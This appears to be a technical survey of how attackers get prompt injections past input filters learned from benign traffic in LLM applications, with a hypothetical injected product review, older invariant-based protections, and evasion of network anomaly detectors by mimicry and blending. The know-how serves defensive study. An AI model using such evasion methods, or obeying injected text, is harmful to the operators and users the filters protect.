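# How attackers evade input filters learned from benign traffic in applications built on language models

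## What learned input filters do and what attackers want from them

An input filter accepts or rejects text before it reaches a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. Operators use filters because much of the incoming text comes from strangers, some of whom want to control what the model does. An operator can write the filter's rules by hand, as a list of known attacks, or derive them from benign traffic, meaning recorded inputs that the operator assumes to be legitimate. The derived rules describe how long those inputs usually are, which characters they contain, and how predictable their wording is. To get past a learned filter, an attacker needs text that resembles past traffic and still makes the model do what the attacker wants.

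### Instructions and data in one string

An LLM-integrated application is software that passes text from users or third parties to a large language model and uses the model's output. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives Amazon's review highlights and Google's AI overviews as examples, and describes how such applications usually work. The developer writes an instruction s, such as a request to summarise some web pages. The data x is the material to work on, often from the open internet. The application joins the two into a single string, s‖x, and sends it to the model f. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token v, it computes a probability p(v | s‖x‖y), where y is the answer so far.

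Nothing in that expression marks where s stops and x starts. Developers do add labels, as in a typical query printed in *StruQ* (2024), which has one heading above the question of whether an email is trying to sell something and another above the email. But the headings are also text, and an ordinary model has no separate channel for them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never executes the field's contents. The article argues that a language model only predicts the next token and has no such boundary to enforce, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

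Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary with text that makes the model follow an attacker's aim instead of the application's. In the notation above, the attacker replaces x with a contaminated version x′ so that f(s‖x′) yields the output the attacker wants. The injection is direct if the user types it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes this case as a user asking the model outright to act against the application's own back end. The injection is indirect if it arrives in retrieved content. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. Its attacker needs no access to the application and can plant text in a web page, an email or a code repository, then wait for somebody else's query to bring it in.

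Attackers' goals vary with what the application can reach. Greshake and colleagues list data theft, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, malware, denial of service and manipulated content, including deliberately wrong summaries. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications in August 2026, and prompt injection came first for the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clear cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but an incident count cannot confirm it.

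### Listing attacks or describing normal input

A deny-list stores patterns from past attacks and rejects any input that matches them. David C advises caution with deny-lists because an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways. Developers fit statistical classifiers to examples of both attacks and legitimate text. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) notes that learned detectors like these tend to generalise better than fixed signatures. They still depend on attacks that somebody has already collected.

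A benign-only detector is a filter that learns what normal input looks like from benign traffic alone and rejects whatever differs from it. It can catch a new attack if the attack looks unusual, but it also rejects unusual legitimate input. The open-source filter prompt-armor combines this approach with checks against known attacks. By its own description, one layer matches more than 40 known patterns, another compares each prompt with 25,160 known attacks, and another has learned only from 5,000 benign prompts. That last layer uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that scores a text as unusual when a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the others.

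An invariant is a learned rule that is simpler and easier to read than a distance score. It is a property that held in every recorded benign case, and the filter enforces it on new ones. Software engineers, who first inferred such properties from program runs, call them "likely" invariants because the runs support them but don't prove them.

### The accepted set and the steering set

Write the filter as rules r₁ to rₖ, each of which is either true or false of a given text. The filter passes a text only if all k rules hold, which gives the accepted set:

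A = {x : r₁(x) and r₂(x) and … and rₖ(x)}

The steering set S contains every input that makes the application do what the attacker wants. Model outputs vary from run to run, so in practice S contains the inputs that succeed with at least a chosen probability. Evasion is possible exactly when A and S overlap, because the attacker can then submit an input that both passes the filter and steers the model. Otherwise, every input that would steer the model fails at least one rule.

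Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, state the same condition for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. An attack on a filtered model succeeds when the filter returns "allow" and a judge also finds the response harmful. They therefore measure the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, separately from the attack success rate, which is the share that both gets through and achieves the aim. The two rates can differ widely, because rewording that moves a text into A may also move it out of S. In their survey of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that low attack success sometimes reflected a model's failure to carry out a disguised request rather than any gain in safety.

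Overlap between A and S makes evasion possible, but the overlapping texts may be hard to find, and a filter can be valuable because it makes them harder to find. The size of the overlap cannot be determined from benign traffic. A is learned from recorded inputs, while S depends on the developer's instruction, the model and the attacker's goal, none of which is in the record. If the operator replaces the model, S changes even though A does not. At most, the record identifies some thousands of texts that did not steer the model, which is not enough to locate the boundary of the set that does. So even if a filter fits its traffic perfectly, with hardly any false alarms, that is no evidence of how well it stops attacks.

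An operator can empty the overlap by making A small enough. For example, an attacker can write very little in a field that accepts only eight-digit order numbers. Free text is harder to restrict this way because the application has to accept inputs that nobody has written before.

### An invented example: the review summariser

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a tool that summarises product reviews. The developer takes 10,000 past reviews, assumes they are legitimate, and learns six rules from them.

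| Rule | What the record shows | What breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length range | 40 to 2,500 characters | a single word, a long essay |
| No links | almost no review has a web address | any web address |
| One language | English | a review in Portuguese |
| Character mix | usual shares of letters, digits and punctuation | encoded text, runs of symbols |
| Perplexity limit | wording that a language model finds fairly predictable | random-looking strings |
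| Distance from typical reviews | closeness in a numerical representation of meaning | a question about tax law |

A seller whose kettle leaks posts a review written to keep the leak out of the summary. This is an indirect injection, because the people who read the summary did not write the review. The first five rules concern form, so a fluent English review of ordinary length passes them whatever its purpose. The distance rule comes closest to checking meaning. Reviews rarely address the summarising software, so a remark that does may move the text away from typical reviews, but the rest of the review can be ordinary talk about kettles.

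The seller could also post a fake review praising the kettle. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from an injection. An injection usually makes the model perform a different task, whereas an adversarial example leaves the task unchanged but corrupts its result. The distinction blurs when the attacker's task is the same as the application's, as it is here, where the attacker wants a summary of the same product with one complaint missing. Liu and colleagues report that their detector works less well in such cases. The steering set covers both injections and adversarial examples, because its definition depends on what the application ends up doing.

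The rules also reject some legitimate reviews. A strict invariant would admit all 10,000 recorded reviews, but real records contain oddities, so the developer sets each rule to exclude the most extreme 0.5%, or 50 reviews. If new reviews resemble old ones, each rule then has a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs that it rejects) of 0.5%. If the rules reject reviews independently of one another, a legitimate review passes all six with probability 0.995⁶ ≈ 0.9704, so the filter rejects 2.96% of legitimate reviews, or nearly 300 in every 10,000. The most it could reject is 3.0%, which would happen if no two rules rejected the same review. If all six rules rejected the same reviews, the total would stay at 0.5%.

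Whether 3% is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. *PromptShield* (2025) points out that benign traffic often greatly outweighs injections, so a deployable detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate. If 100,000 new reviews include ten injections, a filter that catches all ten also rejects about 2,960 honest reviews, and only about one rejection in 300 is an attack. The harm may be small for a summariser, since a rejected review is only left out of the summary, though the language rule would exclude the same group of customers every time. The harm is greater in an application that refuses to answer 3% of its users. To bring the combined rate down to 0.5%, the developer would have to loosen each rule until it excluded only about 8 reviews in 10,000, which would enlarge the accepted set.

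### What the attacker may know

Studies of attacks on machine learning systems commonly state what the attacker knows, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses knowledge as one dimension of its taxonomy. Hong and colleagues define three levels of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, gray-box access adds limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers the model's parameters and gradients. For a learned filter, it helps to treat knowledge of the filter and knowledge of the model separately, because an attacker may know one well and the other hardly at all.

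An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can still guess that it favours normal-looking text. An attacker who can see whether each text is accepted or rejected can search for text that passes, since every answer reveals whether one text lies in A. Simple rules take few answers to find; twelve are enough to locate a single length limit among 4,096 possible values. The review summariser reveals little about whether a review was accepted, because a rejected review and an accepted one that had no effect both leave the summary unchanged. Searching also risks detection. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attempts, and recommends that operators log enough to notice the early failures.

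The three grades don't cover knowledge of similar benign traffic, which may matter most for this family of filters. Product reviews are public, so anyone can collect 10,000 of them, fit the same sort of rules and test drafts against this copy of the filter without sending any to the shop. The copy's exact limits will differ from the original's, but a text well within the copy's limits will probably be within the original's too.

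The most knowledgeable attacker has the rules themselves and can check membership in A exactly. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker close to this for their own detector, one who knows the application's instruction, the model's parameters and the detector, and lacks only a secret key that the defender draws at random. Rules that come from public data contain no such secret, so an operator gains less by hiding them. An adaptive attacker, who designs the input against the particular filter in place, may have any of these levels of knowledge.

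### How far such filters exist

As of October 2026, no published system appears to mine program-style invariants over prompts and enforce them as an input filter. Hong and colleagues, who last updated their collection in May 2026, divide input-level detection into analysing a prompt's text (by statistical features, embeddings or formal languages) and detecting its intent, with no class for mined invariants. Individual parts of the review summariser's filter already exist for prompts, notably the perplexity limit and the distance from benign examples, but only neighbouring fields have combined many small learned rules.

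Researchers are still developing ways to mine invariants from programs. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) presents Oca, a tool that uses a language model to propose candidate invariants and then checks them against program runs. Of 25 real bugs, tests based on Oca's invariants exposed 9, compared with 4 for Daikon, the older tool that Oca builds on.

*TraceAegis* (2025) is the closest in approach to the summariser's filter. It extracts constraints from the normal execution traces of LLM agents (applications in which the model calls tools and takes actions) and flags runs that violate them. Like the filter, it learns from benign records, but it checks the agent's actions instead of the incoming text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also limits an agent's behaviour based on its earlier executions, but it uses malicious traces as well. The paper reports a test in which the malicious traces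 were regenerated with differently worded injections, and concludes that detection depended on the structure of the execution, not on the wording. This is unlikely to hold for a filter on input text, because wording is all it can check.

Other recent systems get their rules from sources other than benign traffic. *AgentGuard* (2026) mines them from failed runs of coding agents. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts checkable rules from an application's system prompt and tool definitions. *SpecGuard* (2026) compiles formal specifications into automata that monitor a dialogue, with no learned detector parameters. *MINE* (2026) does filter text before the model reads it, but it uses no profile of past traffic. It keeps the passages that share the most information with the user's query and drops the rest. A fully adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate against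 it to 23.20% on long documents. Like a learned profile of normal reviews, a relevance filter can miss an injection about kettles when the user's question is also about kettles.

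## Invariants mined from program runs, 1999 to 2012

Programmers often have to change code whose assumptions nobody wrote down. A procedure may work only because some number never falls below zero, and a programmer who doesn't know this can easily break it. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, proposed recovering such assumptions, or invariants, from recordings of the program running. In a longer article with the same title, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) set out the method in full and named the tool Daikon. They aimed to help with maintenance, but within ten years Ernst and others were using Daikon's invariants to protect software from hostile input.

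### How Daikon infers an invariant

Daikon first adds code to the program to record the values of its variables at certain points, such as the beginning and end of each procedure. The programmer then runs the program on a set of test inputs. Each time a run reaches one of those points, the added code records the variables' current values as one sample.

The candidates come from a fixed list of templates, which are rules with blanks for variables. Some concern one variable, for example that x is constant, lies between a and b, or is never zero. Others relate two or three variables, as in x ≤ y or z = ax + by + c, or describe a sequence, for instance that its elements are in order. Daikon fills each template with every variable, pair or triple that fits it. It also computes derived variables, such as the length of a sequence or the sum of its elements, and treats them like recorded ones. It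 can therefore find that an index is always smaller than the length of an array, although no template mentions length.

Daikon then goes through the samples and drops each candidate at the first sample that contradicts it. Checking takes little computation. For z = ax + by + c, for example, three independent samples determine the coefficients, and checking each later sample takes only a few arithmetic operations.

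Ernst and colleagues first tried Daikon on short programs from a textbook by Gries, which formally states what each program requires and guarantees. Daikon recovered every formally stated condition in the two chapters they tested. One program sums an array B of N numbers, and they ran it on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, each between −100 and 100. Daikon found that the result equals the sum of B. It also found that N equals the length of B, a necessary condition the book had left out.

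But it also reported that N lies between 7 and 13. This was true in every run only because of the arrays the researchers happened to generate, and the program would work just as well on an array of 20 elements. The rule disappeared when they drew the arrays from a different distribution. The original samples gave no way to tell this rule from the useful ones, and a filter that enforced them all would reject the array of 20.

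### The chance test

A candidate invariant can also survive by chance. Suppose x is equally likely to take any of r values, one of which is zero. A single observation is nonzero with probability 1 − 1/r, so s independent observations are all nonzero with probability (1 − 1/r)ˢ. Daikon reports "x is never zero" only if this probability is below a chosen limit, which was 0.01 in the published experiments.

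With 100 possibilities, the condition is 0.99ˢ < 0.01. Taking logarithms gives s > ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so Daikon needs 459 observations. After 100 observations, the probability of having missed zero by chance is still 37%. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much smaller limit in practice, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 1% will report thousands of coincidences. A limit of one in a million would require 1,375 observations. They also warn that the limit is only a way to choose which invariants are worth showing to a programmer, not the probability that an invariant fails on future inputs.

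The formula assumes independent observations, but those from the array program were not independent. Daikon reported that the first element of B was never zero at the head of the program's loop. With 201 possible values and 100 random arrays, this would happen by chance about 61% of the time. But the loop head ran 1,107 times, so Daikon counted each array about eleven times. For 1,107 independent observations, the probability would have been only 0.4%. The researchers later changed Daikon to stop recounting unchanged values. Benign traffic can mislead a filter in the same way, since a thousand pasted copies of one review provide no more evidence than one copy.

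### From describing programs to protecting them

An early hint that invariants could expose dangerous values came from *replace*, a 563-line C program that substitutes text. Two programmers were adding a feature to it, using invariants that Daikon had inferred from 100 test runs. They expected one index always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only "smaller or equal". In the runs where the two were equal, they found an index of 101 or more for a 100-element array. The program was accessing memory outside the array, and nobody had noticed despite a suite of 5,542 tests.

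*Living in the comfort zone* (Rinard, 2007) proposed placing a "rectifier" in front of a program to force each input into the program's comfort zone, discarding information if necessary. The comfort zone is the tested region of possible inputs, where people have seen the program behave acceptably. Rinard developed a rectifier for email. His retrospective, *Research in Program Repair and Approximate Computing*, describes the wider research as trying to help programs survive errors acceptably, even if their behaviour is not fully correct.

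*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) used Daikon's invariants to patch programs after failures. Its system, ClearView, protects Windows programs without access to their source code. Monitors stop a program when it tries to jump to code it should not run or writes outside its allocated memory. ClearView then looks near the point of failure for invariants that hold in normal runs but are violated in failing ones. It generates patches that each force one of these invariants to hold, tries them in turn, and keeps one that lets the program keep running.

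In one attack, a web page made the Firefox browser compute a negative length for a string. The routine that copies the string treated the negative number as a very large positive one and wrote downloaded data over memory that controls what the program does next. In the training runs, the length had always been at least one. ClearView's patch set any smaller value to one, and Firefox kept running.

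This attack was part of a red-team exercise, in which outsiders try to break through a defence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired the company Sparta, and eleven of its engineers attacked Firefox 1.0.0 in February 2008. They had ClearView's source code, its learned invariants and the developers' analysis of its weaknesses. The developers had learned the invariants from twelve web pages chosen to exercise functions related to known vulnerabilities.

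Sparta's engineers prepared ten exploits that worked on an unprotected Firefox. The monitors stopped all ten, and ClearView found successful patches for seven. After the exercise, the developers obtained patches for two more, one by considering invariants further up the call chain and the other by adding training pages. Patching the last exploit required a rule comparing a sum of buffer lengths with another length, and Daikon had no template for such a rule.

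The red team also loaded 57 legitimate pages, and none of them caused ClearView to apply a patch. This is limited evidence for an input filter, because ClearView enforces an invariant only after a monitor has detected a failure. The exercise therefore did not measure how often ordinary pages violate the learned invariants. The monitors, which learn nothing from past traffic, also did all the blocking, so an attacker who satisfied every invariant would still have had to get past them.

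### Altering atypical files

*Automatic Input Rectification* (Long, Ganesh and colleagues, 2012) describes SOAP, a system that is closer to an input filter because it checks a file before the application opens it. A parser divides the file into fields, such as the width of an image or the name of its author. SOAP then traces which fields influence how much memory the application allocates or where it writes. This step excluded between 58.3% and 88.7% of the integer fields. From a set of typical files, SOAP learns how large the remaining integers may be, whether they may be negative, how long the text and data fields may be, and how some of these lengths depend on other fields.

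If a new file violates a constraint, SOAP changes the field and adjusts any related fields until all the constraints hold. This prevents errors such as one in Dillo, a small web browser that multiplied an image's width and height to decide how much memory to reserve. If both were very large, the product overflowed and wrapped around to a small number, so Dillo reserved too little memory and wrote the image past the end of it. Dillo's developers had included a size check to prevent this, but the multiplication inside the check could overflow too.

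One constraint that SOAP learned limits the width of PNG images to 1,920 pixels. Suppose the height has the same limit and each pixel takes four bytes. The largest image then needs 1,920 × 1,920 × 4 bytes, or about 14.7 million, far below the roughly two billion at which a signed 32-bit integer overflows. No file within these limits can trigger the overflow, whatever else it contains.

Long and colleagues tested SOAP on five applications: Dillo, Google Picasa, ImageMagick, the VLC media player and the Flash player Swfdec. After SOAP altered known malicious files, the applications processed them correctly. Fewer than 1.57% of the legitimate test files violated any constraint. SOAP alters such files instead of rejecting them, so most of their users would have lost little. Of 110 altered images and videos, 83 looked the same as before, often because SOAP had shortened metadata such as the author's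 name.

### Why the rules stopped these attacks

The attacks on Firefox and Dillo exploited software errors that needed an unusual value, such as a negative length or a huge width. The learned rule constrained that value, and so the cause of the harm. Long and colleagues confirmed this by reading the applications' code. For each malicious file, they located the underlying flaw and checked that no input satisfying the constraints could exploit it. The accepted set and the steering set therefore did not overlap for these flaws, which the typical files alone could not have established.

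Generalising from these cases requires assuming that harmful input must be atypical. Long and colleagues claim only that malicious inputs "often lie outside the comfort zone", and with good reason. Developers test their software on ordinary files and fix the failures they see, so the remaining errors tend to be in code that ordinary files seldom reach. Prompt injection instead relies on a language model's ability to follow instructions in its input, which the model also uses in ordinary operation. If injected text is unusual, it must be for some other reason.

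The older systems also had ways to keep bad examples out of their training data. ClearView discards what it learned from any run that ends in a detected failure, and Long and colleagues screened out files that crashed the application. Undetected errors were already a problem for Daikon. Its recorded runs of *replace* included faulty ones, so it reported a looser rule than the programmers expected. A successful injection into the review summariser produces a fluent summary with a complaint missing, without causing a crash. The review that caused it can then enter the benign record and loosen the next set of rules.

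### What the templates can express about a review

Daikon works only with numbers and sequences of numbers, but it treats characters as numbers, so it can read a review as a sequence of character codes. Its templates can then express limits on the review's length and on the range of its character codes. If the shop stores other fields with the text, the templates can also express the rules that the star rating is one of five values and that no review predates the purchase. Web requests and calls to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) consist largely of such fields, whereas most of a review is free text.

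Daikon would probably report no maximum review length unless the shop's form enforced one. It reports an upper limit only if the values just below it are about as common as an even spread would predict, or if the largest value is suspiciously common, as though something had cut off larger ones. The number of reviews usually tapers off gradually as length increases. The summariser's ceiling of 2,500 characters comes from the developer's decision to exclude the most extreme reviews.

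Users can add their own derived variables to Daikon with a little code. A range template can limit any numeric variable, such as a count of web addresses, a perplexity score or a distance from typical reviews, so all six of the summariser's rules fit the templates once somebody supplies the measurements. The templates can't express the purpose of a sentence. A remark that warns other customers about a leak and a remark that asks the software to omit the leak may have the same length and alphabet and much of the same vocabulary. An input rule also can't require the leak to appear in the summary, because the filter runs before the summary exists. Daikon's rules for the end of a procedure can relate results to inputs, but only after the procedure has run.

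*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* presents Oca, a tool that uses a language model to propose candidate invariants instead of a fixed list of templates. For each procedure, the model reads the code and its documentation and writes invariants as Java expressions. Oca inserts them into the program, runs the existing tests, and keeps every expression that the tests evaluate at least once and that is never false. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of the surviving invariants called a project-specific function, which no Daikon template can do.

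Oca does not test whether an invariant could have held by chance, and instead relies on the model to propose sensible candidates. This seems to work better than Daikon's statistics. In a sample inspected by hand, 18% of Oca's invariants did not hold in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. Enforcing mined rules without reviewing them is therefore risky, since legitimate runs could break most of the rules in a sample like Daikon's.

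A tool like Oca could easily generate the rule that a review should contain no instructions to its reader. But to test that rule against 10,000 past reviews, it would need a function that recognises instructions in ordinary prose. That function would probably be another language model, and the attacker could try to word the review to fool that model too.

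## Statistical profiles of network traffic and the attacks that imitated them, 2002 to 2010

Unlike Daikon, which can read a program's variables, a network device can inspect only the bytes that pass through it. In the early 2000s, researchers built intrusion detection systems that compared those bytes with statistics from earlier traffic and raised an alarm when the difference was too large. Like Long and colleagues' input rectifier, these systems assumed that harmful input is atypical. Other researchers then showed how an attacker could make harmful input look typical by whatever statistics the system used.

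### Profiles of web request fields

*Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks* (Kruegel and Vigna, 2003) describes a system that profiles the values browsers send to programs on a web server, such as the words a user types into a search box. The system reads these values from the server's log and learns a separate profile for each program, so a long value can be normal for a message board and suspicious for a login page.

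The system combines six models. The first scores the length of a value. The second counts how often each character occurs and sorts the counts, ignoring which character each count belongs to. In "passwd", for example, the letter s has a share of 0.33 and the other four letters have 0.17 each. The sorted shares fall gradually in ordinary text, steeply in a long run of one character, and hardly at all in random bytes. Consistently replacing each letter with a different one doesn't help an attacker, because the sorted shares stay the same. The third model infers a grammar from recorded values and checks whether that grammar can produce the new value. The fourth recognises fields that take only a few fixed values. The last two check which parameters appear together and in what order.

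Each model m returns a value pₘ, which is 1 for a completely normal feature and near 0 for an abnormal one. The anomaly score is the weighted sum Σ wₘ(1 − pₘ). By default, the alarm threshold is 10% above the highest score in the training data.

For length, Kruegel and Vigna did not want to assume a bell curve, so they used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It limits how often a value can lie further from the mean than a given distance. For an observed length l, the limit is:

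p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

Suppose that past values have a mean length of 300 characters and a standard deviation of 80, and that a new value has 700. Then p = 80² / 400² = 0.04. If lengths followed a bell curve, a deviation this large would occur about once in 1.7 million values. Kruegel and Vigna deliberately accepted such a weak bound so that only obvious outliers would raise alarms. But a filter that rejected only lengths with p below 0.04 would also let an attacker send a value more than twice as long as the average.

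Kruegel and Vigna tested the system on logs from Google and two universities, and assumed that the logs contained no real attacks.

| Server | Period | Queries | False-positive rate | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 hour | 490,704 | 0.042% | 4,944 |
| UC Santa Barbara | 297 days | 4,617 | 0.065% | 0.01 |
| TU Vienna | 80 days | 713,500 | 0.021% | 1.89 |

Nearly half of the false alarms at Google came from search strings. Some contained unprintable characters, and others were extremely long, for example because a user had pasted a web address into the search box. Kruegel and Vigna suggested that one or two full-time employees could review the alarms.

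To measure detection, Kruegel and Vigna added eleven published exploits to the Vienna log and tested the Code Red worm on a separate server. The system detected all of them, although no single model did. But nobody had designed these exploits to evade the system. Kruegel and Vigna acknowledged that an attacker who knew what a legitimate query looked like could easily satisfy the models that checked which parameters were present and in what order.

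### Byte frequencies and byte sequences

PAYL, a detector from 2004, does not need to know where one field ends and the next begins. Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, describe how it counts the 256 possible byte values in a packet's payload, the content that follows the headers. For each network service and payload length, PAYL learns the average share ȳᵢ of each byte value i and its standard deviation σᵢ. It then computes how far a new payload, with shares xᵢ, lies from this profile:

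d(x, ȳ) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ȳᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The full version also accounts for measurements that vary together, but PAYL treats the byte values as independent to save computation. The small constant α, set to 0.001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero. Some recent detectors apply the full Mahalanobis distance to a language model's internal representations.

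If a letter usually makes up 8% of a payload, with a standard deviation of 1%, then a payload in which it makes up 10% adds 0.02 / 0.011, or about 1.8, to the distance. A byte value that never occurred in training adds 10 if it makes up 1% of the payload. PAYL is therefore good at detecting machine code in web requests, which consist mostly of printable characters.

Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on simulated traffic that DARPA had commissioned in 1999. They trained it on twelve days without attacks, and it detected 57 of 97 later attacks with a false-positive rate below 1% for each service. On web traffic, it detected nearly all the attacks with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. It did worse on email and remote logins, whose content varies much more. One well-hidden attack was a fake email that sent its reader to a malicious website through an address that looked normal.

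PAYL was also tested on real traffic to a web server at Columbia University. After training on traffic from August 2003, it flagged 1.3% of the packets from September. Many of these packets came from PDF uploads, which had become common because students were applying to the university.

PAYL ignores the order of bytes, so an attacker can rearrange a payload without changing its distance. In 2006, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, presented a detector that stores every sequence of n consecutive bytes found in the training traffic. It scores a new packet by the share of its sequences that are unfamiliar:

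score = N_new / T

Here, N_new is the number of sequences that never occurred in training, and T is the total number in the packet. A packet with 1,000 sequences, 150 of them new, scores 0.15.

Anagram records which byte sequences occur but not how often, because the frequencies would be unreliable. There are more than a trillion possible five-byte sequences, while a packet contains only about a thousand. In 90 hours of traffic at Columbia, about a third of the distinct five-byte sequences occurred exactly once. Anagram stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that always identifies a stored sequence but occasionally reports a new one as stored.

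Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on those 90 hours and tested it on the next 72, along with traffic from six worms and other attacks. Using five-byte sequences, Anagram detected all six attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.006%, compared with 0.089% for a version that used sequence frequencies. They reduced false positives further by adding a list of sequences from known attacks and viruses, so the full system does not rely on benign traffic alone.

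### Imitating normal behaviour

Wang and Stolfo argued in 2004 that PAYL would resist imitation because an attacker would not know what traffic normally reached the victim and would have to eavesdrop for a long time to find out. But researchers had already demonstrated imitation against a different kind of monitor, one that checks system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program.

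In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), David Wagner and Paolo Soto studied monitors based on a design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues. These monitors recorded the short sequences of system calls in normal runs and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of attack. In a mimicry attack, an attacker who has taken over a program adds dummy calls until every short sequence is familiar. For example, if the monitor has recorded only the pairs AB, BC and CD, an attacker who needs call A followed by call D can run A, B, C, D, with B and C as dummies.

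The calls in this attack match the recorded sequences. The attacker needs to know how the monitor works and which sequences are normal, and the disguise makes the attack longer. Dummy calls were easy to create because the monitors ignored each call's arguments, so trying to open a nonexistent file looked the same as trying to open any other file. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*, responded by modelling the arguments as well.

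Spammers used a similar technique with words, which Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). The filters they attacked had learned from both spam and legitimate mail, and weighted each word by which of the two it suggested. A spammer could leave the advertisement unchanged and append words common in legitimate mail until the message's total score fell below the filter's threshold.

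Here the attacker only has to match the total score of normal mail, so the message as a whole need not look normal. Lowd and Meek found that a spammer who got no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding at most 150 words. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones passed, 30 words were enough. The added words do little to weaken the advertisement, since a human reader can ignore them.

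### Blending an attack into web traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed how to evade PAYL with an exploit for Windows Media Services. The attack replaces the most common bytes in its machine code with the most common bytes in normal traffic. A short decoder, sent with the code, reverses the replacement on the target computer. Before sending the packet, the attacker pads it until its overall byte frequencies are close to normal.

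The amount of padding depends on the most overused byte. Let f̂ᵢ be the share of byte i in the encoded code and fᵢ its share in normal traffic. Padding cannot remove a byte that is too common, only dilute it. For an exact match, the length must therefore grow by at least this factor:

δ = maxᵢ (f̂ᵢ / fᵢ)

If the most overused byte makes up 12% of the encoded code and 8% of normal traffic, δ is the ratio of the two, 1.5, so 400 bytes of code must grow to 600. The attacker tries to choose replacements that keep δ small.

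Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew PAYL's algorithm and controlled a computer that already communicated with the target. The attacker did not know the exact threshold or have PAYL's learned profile, but could build a similar profile from observed traffic. They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic at a university department, about 4.4 million packets, and built the attacker's profile from the following day's traffic. The attacker's profile of single bytes became stable after 8 to 14 packets of the relevant length. For a version of PAYL that used pairs of adjacent bytes, the profile became stable after 18 to 40 packets. The attacker therefore did not need the long period of eavesdropping on which Wang and Stolfo had relied.

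PAYL detected every attack made with CLET, an older tool that added padding but did not replace bytes, even at thresholds far above the scores of the blended attacks. The blended attack evaded PAYL even when Fogla and colleagues lowered the threshold enough to flag 10% of normal packets. At that false alarm rate, the attacker needed three packets of 1,460 bytes to evade the single-byte version, compared with one packet at a rate of 0.1%. Smaller packets were harder to disguise because they had less room for padding. With 418-byte packets and the 10% rate, one way of encoding the attack code needed 17 packets, and another failed.

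The extra packets were almost no burden to this attacker, because the exploit had to send about 10,000 bytes anyway to trigger the overflow, which left plenty of room for padding. Using pairs of bytes made PAYL only marginally harder to evade. Attacks scored higher, but so did normal traffic, so the operator had to raise the threshold.

### Why computational hardness did not help

To match byte pairs exactly, the attacker has to find a one-for-one replacement of byte values such that every pair in the encoded code also occurs in normal traffic. If each byte value is drawn as a point and each pair as an arrow, the diagram of the attack has to fit inside the diagram of normal traffic. Fogla and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case without the computing time becoming impractical as the problem grows. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection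 Systems* (2006), Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee showed that generating an attack that matches a normal profile as closely as possible is also NP-complete in general.

Attackers could still evade PAYL despite these results, because they do not need the closest match to normal traffic. Any payload that scores below the threshold passes, and the operator has to set the threshold high enough to allow for variation in legitimate traffic. Fogla and colleagues used a fast method that assigns the most frequent pairs in the attack to the most frequent pairs in normal traffic, as long as the assignments are consistent. The resulting attack still contains some unfamiliar pairs, but few enough to pass.

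NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular attack on a particular server may be much easier. Fogla and Lee translated the problem into standard forms that already had good general-purpose solvers, and also proposed a simple search that improves an attack step by step. An attacker who still cannot find a good match can change the problem, for instance by spreading the code over more packets. Replacing each byte with several can avoid byte pairs not found in normal traffic, but it makes the attack much larger. An operator could force attackers to solve the hard version only by requiring traffic to match the profile almost exactly, a test that much legitimate traffic would also fail.

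### Secret measurements

A defender can try to keep part of a detector's measurement secret so that attackers don't know exactly what it measures. Fogla and colleagues proposed a version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes separated by a secret distance, or combines several such distances, but they reported only preliminary results.

Wang and colleagues tested Anagram against a modified blended attack, padded with long web addresses from the target site that contained only familiar sequences. Anagram still detected every version, because the decoder and the encoded code took up 15% to 20% of each packet. In the worst case, detection required a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, many times the rate needed for ordinary worms.

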